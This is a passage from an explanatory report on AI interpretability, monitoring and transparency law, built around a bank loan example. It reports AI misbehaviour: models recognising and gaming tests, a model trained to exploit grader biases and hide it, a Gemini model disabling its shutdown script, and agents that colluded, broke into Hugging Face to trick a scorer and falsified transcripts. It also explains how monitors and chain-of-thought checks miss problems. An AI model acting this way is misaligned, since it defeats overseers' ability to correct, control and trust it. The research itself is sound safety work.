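This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the copies on summaries of text, which kept the descriptions in readable English, but many details were still false. For example, a description might name a particular Korean king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements were more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring words.

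In an outside test on a smaller model, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that a system first trained on entirely implausible statements could rebuild activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are true. Developers would do better to treat them as leads to check by other means.

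### Faults that developers have traced

Early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but references to Russian appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

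This is the best case for using internal tools in debugging, because the researchers could check the lead without relying on the tool. The developers also learned from it that they needed to repair the faulty data, which a rule against answering in Russian would have left in place.

In another case, the model had to use a calculator program for a sum whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the program to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some of the descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph showed that units for "ends in 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and that they outweighed a unit for "ends in 92" from the calculator's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out the sum in advance and was not planning to deceive anyone.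 The repair should therefore teach the model to report the disagreement.

Looking inside a model can also show whether a test still measures what developers think it does. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes an audit of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising the tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%.

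Later models also show signs of recognising tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 26% of problems from a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. These figures are useful for comparisons but not as absolute rates. The researchers sampled fifty points in each response and counted the response if at least one description mentioned a test, so sampling more points would probably have raised both percentages.

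Some faults are easier to trace through the training data than through the activations. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their training data, described one such case in September 2026. Its model Olmo had become more willing to comply with harmful requests after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced part of the change to pairs in which the answer marked as better encouraged compliance and the one marked as worse discouraged it. Goodfire then made targeted changes to the data and measured whether the fault shrank while the model kept its other gains. Its method also showed that the model had become more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change nobody had thought to test for.

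### Searching for a planted objective

These successes don't show how often internal tools miss a fault, because nobody knows how many faults the models had. Researchers can measure the miss rate by planting faults and asking others to find them.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it expected to earn a high score from the program that graded its answers in training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases in such programs, including scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing of this investigated the model. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and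 all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result shows the value of access more clearly than the value of internal tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with AI agents as auditors and varied which tools and data the agents could use. Without the training data, agents that could read text descriptions of the activations found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. According to Anthropic, agents without the descriptions found it less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had units for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the objective that connected the quirks.

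This is an improvement, but about six in seven audits still failed. The test was also easier in one respect than auditing an unknown model, because the researchers trained their tools on a layer where earlier work had found signs of the hidden objective. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but missed the objective, and a developer auditing a new model would not know in advance which layer to read.

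A plain text search sometimes worked just as well. When the agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often looked for terms like "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost immediately, so the text descriptions added nothing. Agents with the data from every stage did worse, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

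### Single neurons and trained classifiers

Sparse autoencoders and text descriptions both require a lot of extra training. Shone and Dunlap asked whether developers could use the model's own neurons instead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, they tested this on models with public weights. In these models, a neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the running total that later layers read. Its activation can therefore serve as a detector, and its list of numbers can serve as a steering vector. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions of them, and the words that their outputs promoted. (How many neurons a person can read in this way is a separate question, which comes up later.)

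The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods did. A developer who has a few thousand labelled examples is probably better off training a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has labelled examples of it yet.

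Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden, including backdoors, which appear only in response to a trigger. For a developer, this comparison may be more useful than the detectors, because it narrows the search to what the latest round of training changed.

They then examined models other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models do badly on questions about the subject, so they pass the obvious check. But most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. The loan network could have the same problem after a repair. It might stop counting debt in an applicant's favor in the cases the company tests, but keep the link between debt and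 home ownership, which could resurface with applicants unlike those in the test.

### The dispute over practical usefulness

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, but in March 2025 it published negative results and lowered the work's priority. The team had expected classifiers built on an autoencoder's units to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text, because readable units seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this was mostly false, and that results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. Autoencoders also did not beat simple steering for the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

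The team blames part of its slow progress on how it measured success. It had tracked how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active units, but nobody could say what a 10% improvement would let a developer do. It now wants researchers to choose a practical task early, such as finding a hidden goal, and to start with the methods that take the least effort. For example, the Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and the team fixed this without examining any activations. It read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions were the cause, and changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority. The model then complied every time.

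Critics worry that this approach favours quick results. One reply to the post argues that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team thinks researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and suggests checking after about two weeks whether a line of research is making progress.

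There is also a practical argument for the more ambitious research. A probe needs labelled examples, which exist only for faults that someone has already imagined, so it could not have suggested that Claude's Russian answers came from badly translated training data. DeepMind's team accepts much of this argument. It considers autoencoders powerful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, and recommends building a labelled dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

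The later evidence fits that division of labour fairly well. Shone and Dunlap's neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers at a known task, while text descriptions helped agents find an objective that nobody had told them to look for. But autoencoders also did badly in that search, so a method that needs no labels won't necessarily discover much. DeepMind's insistence on practical tests seems right for judging tools that developers might use now, but it is less helpful for deciding which research might lead to better ones.

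Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal was once to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. It now focuses more on work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2, according to its system card, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The low-effort method that worked on Gemini will be less useful if models do more of their computation without writing it out.

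### Who gets to look

All the internal tools described here need the activations, and most also need the weights. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually get neither. The software company can train probes on its own loan network but not on the rented language model that reads the bank statements. It can still vary the statements and compare the results, as the DeepMind team did with its prompts. If it finds a fault, it can work around it or report it, but it can't look inside the model for the cause.

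Some outsiders are getting closer access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They are to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about publication and conflicts of interest.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which is backed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Goodfire clearly has skills that OpenAI wants, but an assessor has a reason to be lenient if the company it assesses might later buy it.

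A software company that can't expect such access could build on a model with public weights. It could then train probes and switch units off, but it might still be unable to find the training examples that caused a fault. Goodfire could find such examples for Olmo because Ai2 had also published the preference data, the training recipes and versions of the model saved during training.

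## What must operators see to monitor a running system?

The bank now puts the repaired loan network into service. As the operator, it has to notice trouble in time to act, which it can often do without knowing the cause. If the network starts refusing farmers twice as often within a week, the bank can send every farmer's application to a loan officer the same day and leave the software company to find out why.

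Explanations of a model's parts may not help much with this. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses AI agents, in which a language model works through a task in steps and uses tools such as search engines or payment systems. It gives the hypothetical example of an observer trying to diagnose an agent's failure with heat maps, attention weights and tool logs. Each of these may accurately describe one component, but the failure can come from the way each step's output feeds into the next. Suppose the bank also runs such an agent, based on a rented language model, to ask applicants for missing documents, update their files and pay out approved loans.

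### Records

For the loan network, the bank should record the input figures, the score, the version of the model, the officer's decision and the later repayments. Without the version, it couldn't tell whether a jump in refusals came from a new model or from new applicants. For the agent, it should record the instructions, every use of a tool, what the tool returned and any reasoning that the provider makes available. (The law requires some operators to keep records, as the next section explains.)

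Operators need to see an agent's actions as well as the final state of the bank's files, because the final state would not show that an agent had opened a famous customer's file without changing it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) mentions a benchmark for agents that, for this reason, checks individual responses as well as the end state. It also points out that logs show what an agent did only after it has acted.

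### Drift and calibration

A network can get worse without changing at all, because the applicants change. Banks often check for this kind of drift with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here e is a group's share of applicants in the original data, a is its share now, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the self-employed made up 10% of applicants and now make up 20%. They contribute 0.1 × ln(2) = 0.069 and everyone else contributes −0.1 × ln(0.8 / 0.9) = 0.012, so the index is 0.081. A common rule of thumb is that anything below 0.1 is stable. But if the network is too strict with self-employed applicants, the number of unfair refusals has roughly doubled. The bank would do better to set its thresholds by how much harm a shift would do.

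The index also misses changes in what the figures mean. If a large local employer is about to close, applicants may report the same incomes as last year and be much less likely to repay. To detect this, the bank has to compare the network's stated confidence with what borrowers actually did. These figures are invented:

| Stated chance of repayment | Loans | Repaid | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
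| 95% | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| 85% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The average gap, weighted by the number of loans, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 3 percentage points. A monthly report that gave only this average would look reassuring, although the network overestimates the riskiest borrowers' repayment rate by 15 points. Chance would typically move the rate in a group of 100 by about 4 points, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 15. Full repayment takes years, so the bank should also watch early signs such as a missed first payment.

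### Detectors that read internal activity

An operator with access to a model's activations can try to catch a bad action before it happens. Tatsat and Shater, of Barclays, tested this on two models with public weights, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They used sparse autoencoders to convert the activations from just before each step of an agent's work into units, then trained two probes, the small classifiers described in the last section, on those units. One probe estimated whether the step required a tool. The other rated the next tool use as low-risk, such as looking something up, medium-risk, or high-risk, such as logging in or sending a message to an outsider.

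For GPT-OSS, the risk probe was right 90.3% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 88.8% it would have scored by always answering "low", since 876 of the 987 cases were low-risk. Of the 69 high-risk cases, the probe identified 49 and rated 17 as low-risk. In a replay of recorded tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool in 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the other probe flagged about three-quarters of these failures. In a bank, such a failure might be an agent answering a question about lending rules from memory.

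Simpler probes of the raw activations were more accurate on data similar to the training data. Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoders because they let a reviewer see which units set off a warning. This worked well for Gemma, where the five units they list for risk all concerned passwords, accounts or logging in. For GPT-OSS, one of the five was labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would not help a reviewer much.

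The detectors can also go out of date. Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on a second benchmark without retraining them. The tool-need probe was right in 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. But the probe's error rates imply that about 88% of those steps required a tool, so always answering "yes" would have done as well or better. Tatsat and Shater conclude that operators must recalibrate the thresholds for a new set of tools. They propose that a bank could use such probes to allow an agent's action, hold it for review or block it. The evidence so far comes from public data, not a bank's live systems.

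### Rare events and false alarms

Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose the bank's agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor catches 95% of the bad actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 real alerts and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, or 10,094 in total. The share of alerts that are real is

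b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of actions that are bad, s is the share of bad actions that the monitor catches and f is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Here the result is 0.94%, or about one alert in 106.

If each alert takes five minutes to review, the bank needs about 840 hours of work, which is nearly six people's time if the million actions happen in a month. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every nine hours. People who dismiss false alarms all day are likely to start dismissing alerts without looking, and the bank would then catch fewer than the 95% of real cases that the monitor flags. Blocking every flagged action automatically would remove the review work, but it would interrupt 9,999 legitimate actions.

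| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 5 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 5 |
| First monitor, then an equally good second check on its alerts | 90 | 100 | 10 |

A perfect catch rate would barely change the workload. With a second check, almost half of the alerts would be real, but five more actions would be missed. The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake an ordinary password reset for an attack, most of the false alarms will remain after the second check. A check that uses different evidence, such as a call to the customer, should therefore help more than a second copy of the same monitor.

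SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation raised an alert at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions, few enough for a team to review. These figures don't show how much the monitor missed. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice.

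OpenAI now runs a similar monitor for customers. The monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, according to OpenAI's guide for operators, *Misalignment monitoring*. Someone should review the agent's actions after a flag, but a flag does not prove that the agent did anything wrong. The monitor can also miss problems, so OpenAI advises operators to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

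The review also runs separately from the agent's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI introduced continuous monitoring and 30-minute alerts, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Operators alerted within half an hour could stop an attack that lasts for days, but the bank's agent can pay out a loan in seconds, so the bank needs a check that runs before any payment is made.

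### Why written reasoning can be monitored

Many agents write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model can read it for signs of trouble. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which gives two reasons why this monitoring can work.

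Language models must write things down to solve hard problems. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, information passes up through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through the text the model has already written. If a calculation has more successive steps than the layers can handle, the model must therefore write out intermediate results, much as a person doing long division needs paper. People can usually read this text because the models learned to write from human language.

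The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning from habit, even when they could manage without it. In tests, models that misbehaved often wrote down what they were about to do. A monitor that depends on this habit can still catch misbehavior, but it offers weaker assurance. Korbak and colleagues stress that written reasoning can omit what matters, so a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

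They also warn that this opportunity may not last. Further training could make the reasoning less readable if it rewards only correct answers or rewards reasoning for looking good. New designs might let models do long calculations without writing any text. The paper recommends that developers measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to release. For example, if the measure falls during training, a developer could release an earlier version of the model.

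### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI published such measurements in December 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, and introduces 13 evaluations to measure it. Some resemble the hint experiments described earlier, but test whether a monitor can tell that a change in the input affected the agent's answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can tell which solution the agent used. A third kind tests whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

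*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly passes. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The bank's monitor in the example above would score 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, although 99% of its alerts were false. A monitor that caught 90% of bad actions and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others would score only 0.90 but raise about 1,090 alerts instead of 10,094. The score works for comparing models, but an operator choosing a monitor also needs to know how rare bad actions are.

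OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped, more because of its new reasoning than its new answers. Several leading models also scored highly in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer.

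OpenAI also found that training by trial and error had not noticeably reduced monitorability, but it studied two training runs and warned that much longer training might reduce it. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial fall. On the same kind of evaluations, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap was because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When the two models wrote equally long chains of thought, the gap narrowed but did not close in every test.

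Monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. Part of this improvement is not real, because in one test it came mostly from two cases in which the monitor had misread Sol. Monitors given both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's own system is, generally did worse with Astra.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests, summarised in the system card, suggest why written reasoning may become less useful. The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning, with difficulty expressed in minutes. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training, but *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes more generally that recent leading models have become more capable without written reasoning. If models need to write less, the first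 of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons applies to fewer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. OpenAI still released Astra, mainly because its other tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security restrictions.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Developers can improve monitorability by training for it, although it remains unclear whether the gains survive further training. The paper also distinguishes three ways monitoring fails. If the bank's agent pays the wrong account, its reasoning may have omitted the relevant information or expressed it in a form no one could understand, or the monitor may have missed it even though it was stated clearly. A better monitor can fix only the last of these.

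A new model design does not necessarily make monitoring harder. DiffusionGemma produces text by a different process from ordinary language models, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds it about as easy to monitor as its conventional counterpart, even though it writes shorter reasoning. The paper uses OpenAI's evaluations, which are now public. Beam's developers used the same evaluations and report in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that Beam matched a similar-sized model on tests of whether a monitor could follow its steps.

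Many operators cannot use these methods because they never receive the full reasoning. The UK institute found that the reasoning summaries OpenAI gives customers were often missing, in up to 80% of cases during long simulated cyberattacks. A bank that rents the model behind its agent should therefore expect to rely on its own records of the agent's actions and on the provider's monitor.

### Reconstructing an incident

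When monitoring fails, operators need records of what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices.

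METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing an agent's actions and unedited chain of thought, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Reconstructed times let the investigators follow events from the first message on the evening of July 8, to the posting of working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, to the break-in on July 11.

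The investigators learned something different from each kind of record. The messages showed how the agents divided up the work, including one agent that sent hundreds of assignments. The recorded actions showed what the agents did to Hugging Face's computers. The agents' reasoning indicated that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. With only a log of actions, the investigators could have wrongly concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The reasoning also showed that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task.

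The records were not entirely reliable. Agents had falsified actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. Some activity was missing, and resetting an agent's workspace could erase recent events from its transcript but not its messages on the board. An operator should therefore keep at least two independent records where the agent can't change them.

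Incomplete records also led to mistakes. METR at first thought the word "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. It learned that this was an agent's name only on its third visit, when OpenAI supplied fuller data. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI models, which were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

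Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages through a system meant for installing software. A simple count of activity on that system might have alerted operators earlier, long before anyone understood the agents' motives. OpenAI had previously monitored employees' coding agents and many of its training runs. It now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, including tests, and the monitor can page staff who can stop the work.

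According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which models were involved, what the conditions were, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. The bank could prepare for most of this by recording its agent's model version, instructions, permissions and active checks alongside each action. To get the agent's full reasoning, the bank would need a contract requiring the provider to keep that reasoning and release it after an incident.

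## How should risk set the level of transparency?

Most people accept that riskier systems call for more transparency. A bank has good reason to negotiate for full records of an agent that pays out loans, while a streaming service has little reason to do the same for software that suggests films, because even its worst suggestions do little harm. People still disagree about how to measure the risk, who should receive the information, and what to do about models that have thousands of uses.

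### The argument for proportion

Transparency costs money, and it prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. A rough estimate of its yearly benefit is

N × p × h × c

where N is the number of decisions, p is the share that are wrong, h is the average harm of a wrong decision and c is the share of that harm that disclosure prevents.

Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year and gets 2% wrong, and each wrong answer costs a customer €5. The harm totals €10,000 a year. A bank that decides 10,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 3% of them, at a cost of €2,000 each, does €600,000 of harm. If explanations and appeals would prevent a third of the harm in both cases, they are worth about €3,300 a year to the shop's customers and €200,000 to the bank's applicants. If they cost €50,000 a year to run, they are worthwhile only for the bank.

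People need information earlier when the harm can't be undone. If it can be undone, an explanation afterwards and a way to appeal may be enough. For example, a loan applicant who learns that the bank counted someone else's late payment can still get the loan. But learning why software missed a tumour a year ago helps a patient very little, so when harm is irreversible, the evidence has to reach someone who can stop the system, such as a certifier, before it goes into use.

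The level of transparency should also depend on whether people can avoid the system. Viewers who dislike a film service's suggestions can cancel, and the company will notice. But if every bank in a region buys the same neural network to score loan applications, a farmer it scores too low can't go elsewhere. The farmer can only contest the decision, which requires knowing the reasons for it.

Showing a system to more kinds of people helps because they notice different faults. If loan officers, applicants and outside testers each independently found half of the faults, together they would find 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. Real groups find more of the same faults than this assumes, but the applicant is likely to be the only one who knows that a late payment belongs to someone else with the same name, and a tester the only one who notices that the network is too strict with plumbers.

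The estimate treats a small loss to many people as equal to the ruin of a few, so a bank should at least calculate it separately for groups such as farmers. It also leaves out any duty to explain a decision, though many people would say that someone refused a loan or a benefit is owed a reason even if the reason prevents no harm.

In practice, nobody knows p until someone has tested the system, and the developer usually holds the test results. If developers could rate their own risk without showing evidence, those who had tested least could report the lowest risk. Developers therefore have to disclose some information to an independent party before the risk is rated.

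A high-risk system needs more evidence behind it, but much of that evidence should go to people other than the user. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often made people accept more wrong advice, so making transparency proportional to risk doesn't mean giving users of the riskiest systems the longest explanations.

### A scale with testable levels

A requirement for "more transparency" is hard to write into a contract unless someone can check whether it has been met. In 2021 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 7001, that is meant to make transparency checkable for autonomous systems, including software such as chatbots and diagnostic programs. It sets separate levels, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and the lawyers and expert witnesses who advise in disputes.

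The roboticist Alan Winfield, who led the work on the standard, had earlier co-written a position paper with the same basic idea. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) argued that a system's designers, its users and society's regulators each need reassurance about its behaviour, and that each group's needs should determine how transparent the system is to them and in what way.

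For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A description of how the system works, with examples of what to expect |
| 2 | Interactive training in which the user can rehearse situations |
| 3 | An answer on request to "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer on request to "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to what the user needs |

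The other groups each have their own scale of levels. For the public, the lowest level is being able to tell that they are dealing with a machine. Investigators need recordings of what the system did and, at higher levels, of its decisions and the reasons for them. Certifiers need evidence of how the developer designed and checked the system, and lawyers need to establish who was responsible for what. An assessor tests each level by checking whether the system demonstrably has the required feature. The level a given system must reach depends on an assessment of its risks and is not fixed by the standard.

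This improves on a general promise of openness, because a buyer can put "level 4 for users" in a contract and an assessor can check whether the system meets it. But checking that a feature exists does not show that its output is true. The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour. Almost any chatbot will answer "why did you just do that?", but the hint experiments showed that such answers often leave out the real cause. An assessor would therefore also need to test whether the explanations are faithful.

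The five groups also leave out the loan applicant, who does not use the network but is more than a bystander. The levels for users fit applicants fairly well. At level 3, applicants would learn why the bank refused them, and at level 4, they would learn what the network would do if they earned $5,000 more.

### Four systems on the scale

Four systems might score as follows on a scale of this kind, with affected persons included in the public. The scores are a judgement about what each group should receive, and the standard does not prescribe them.

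| System | Users | Affected persons and public | Certifiers | Investigators | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Loan scorer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Diagnostic aid | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A help page is enough for the film recommender. Some viewers will enjoy a line such as "because you watched three westerns", but they would lose little without it. The risk score would rise if the same software chose news or videos for children.

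Customers who use the chatbot need to know that it is a machine, what it can't do and how to reach a person. A button asking the chatbot to explain its answers would add little while its explanations of itself are unreliable. A stored copy of the conversation is more useful, because the customer and the company can both read it if they disagree about a promised refund.

The loan scorer rates high in every column because applicants can't easily avoid it and its errors can affect them for years. Most of those errors are reversible, however, so much of the benefit of transparency comes from explaining refusals and hearing appeals.

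With the diagnostic aid, the certifier matters most, because it takes thousands of scans to discover that the software misses 8% of small tumours in women under 40, and a doctor sees only one scan at a time. The patient scores lower than the loan applicant because explaining what would change the result is of little use to someone who can't alter a shadow on a scan the way an applicant can reduce a debt. Patients still need to know that software was involved, how often it is wrong and why the doctor agreed with it.

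### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union has written a version of proportion into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts systems into tiers. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Certain others, including chatbots and deepfakes, mainly require notices or labels, and the Act asks very little of the rest, which would include the film recommender. General-purpose models have separate rules. (The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer".)

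A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes scoring people's creditworthiness but not detecting fraud. The loan scorer is therefore high-risk, and so are most diagnostic aids.

A developer can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people, as a credit scorer does. A developer that makes this argument must document its reasoning and register the system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shortened the register entry but kept the registration requirement, and national authorities can still request the full assessment. This partly addresses the worry about developers rating their own risk, as long as the authorities have enough staff to request the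 assessments.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for operators to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and what could lower it, foreseeable risks, and how to collect and read the system's logs. The bank could use these requirements to demand most of what it needs from the software company.

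The Act's wording is looser on the points in dispute. The developer must give performance figures for particular groups "when appropriate", and describe the system's ability to explain its outputs "where applicable". A developer could argue that its network has no such ability and that good error rates let the bank interpret a score correctly. If an authority accepted this, a deep network with no explanation method could comply. The Act also doesn't require explanations to be faithful, although the instructions must be correct.

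*Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires human oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. These duties can conflict, because explanations that help a loan officer interpret a score can also make the officer rely on it too much. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the Act also requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

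High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and banks keep them as part of the records that financial law requires. Six months is short for a loan, since a borrower may default three years later. Operators of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used.

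Article 50 requires developers to design chatbots, agents and avatars so that people know they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission. *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The bank's agent, which writes to applicants about missing documents, would need to give this notice. Developers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content. Operators must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and unreviewed AI-written texts on matters of public interest, according to the Commission.

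Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must describe their models' capabilities and limits to the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. They must also keep fuller technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office. Developers who release models under open-source licences are exempt from much of the documentation, unless their models are among the most powerful. Article 53 gives the software company in the loan example a right to some information about the language model it rents, but not to the model's weights or activations.

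### What applies in December 2026

Older guides to the AI Act give the wrong dates because Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026, weeks before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of new general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
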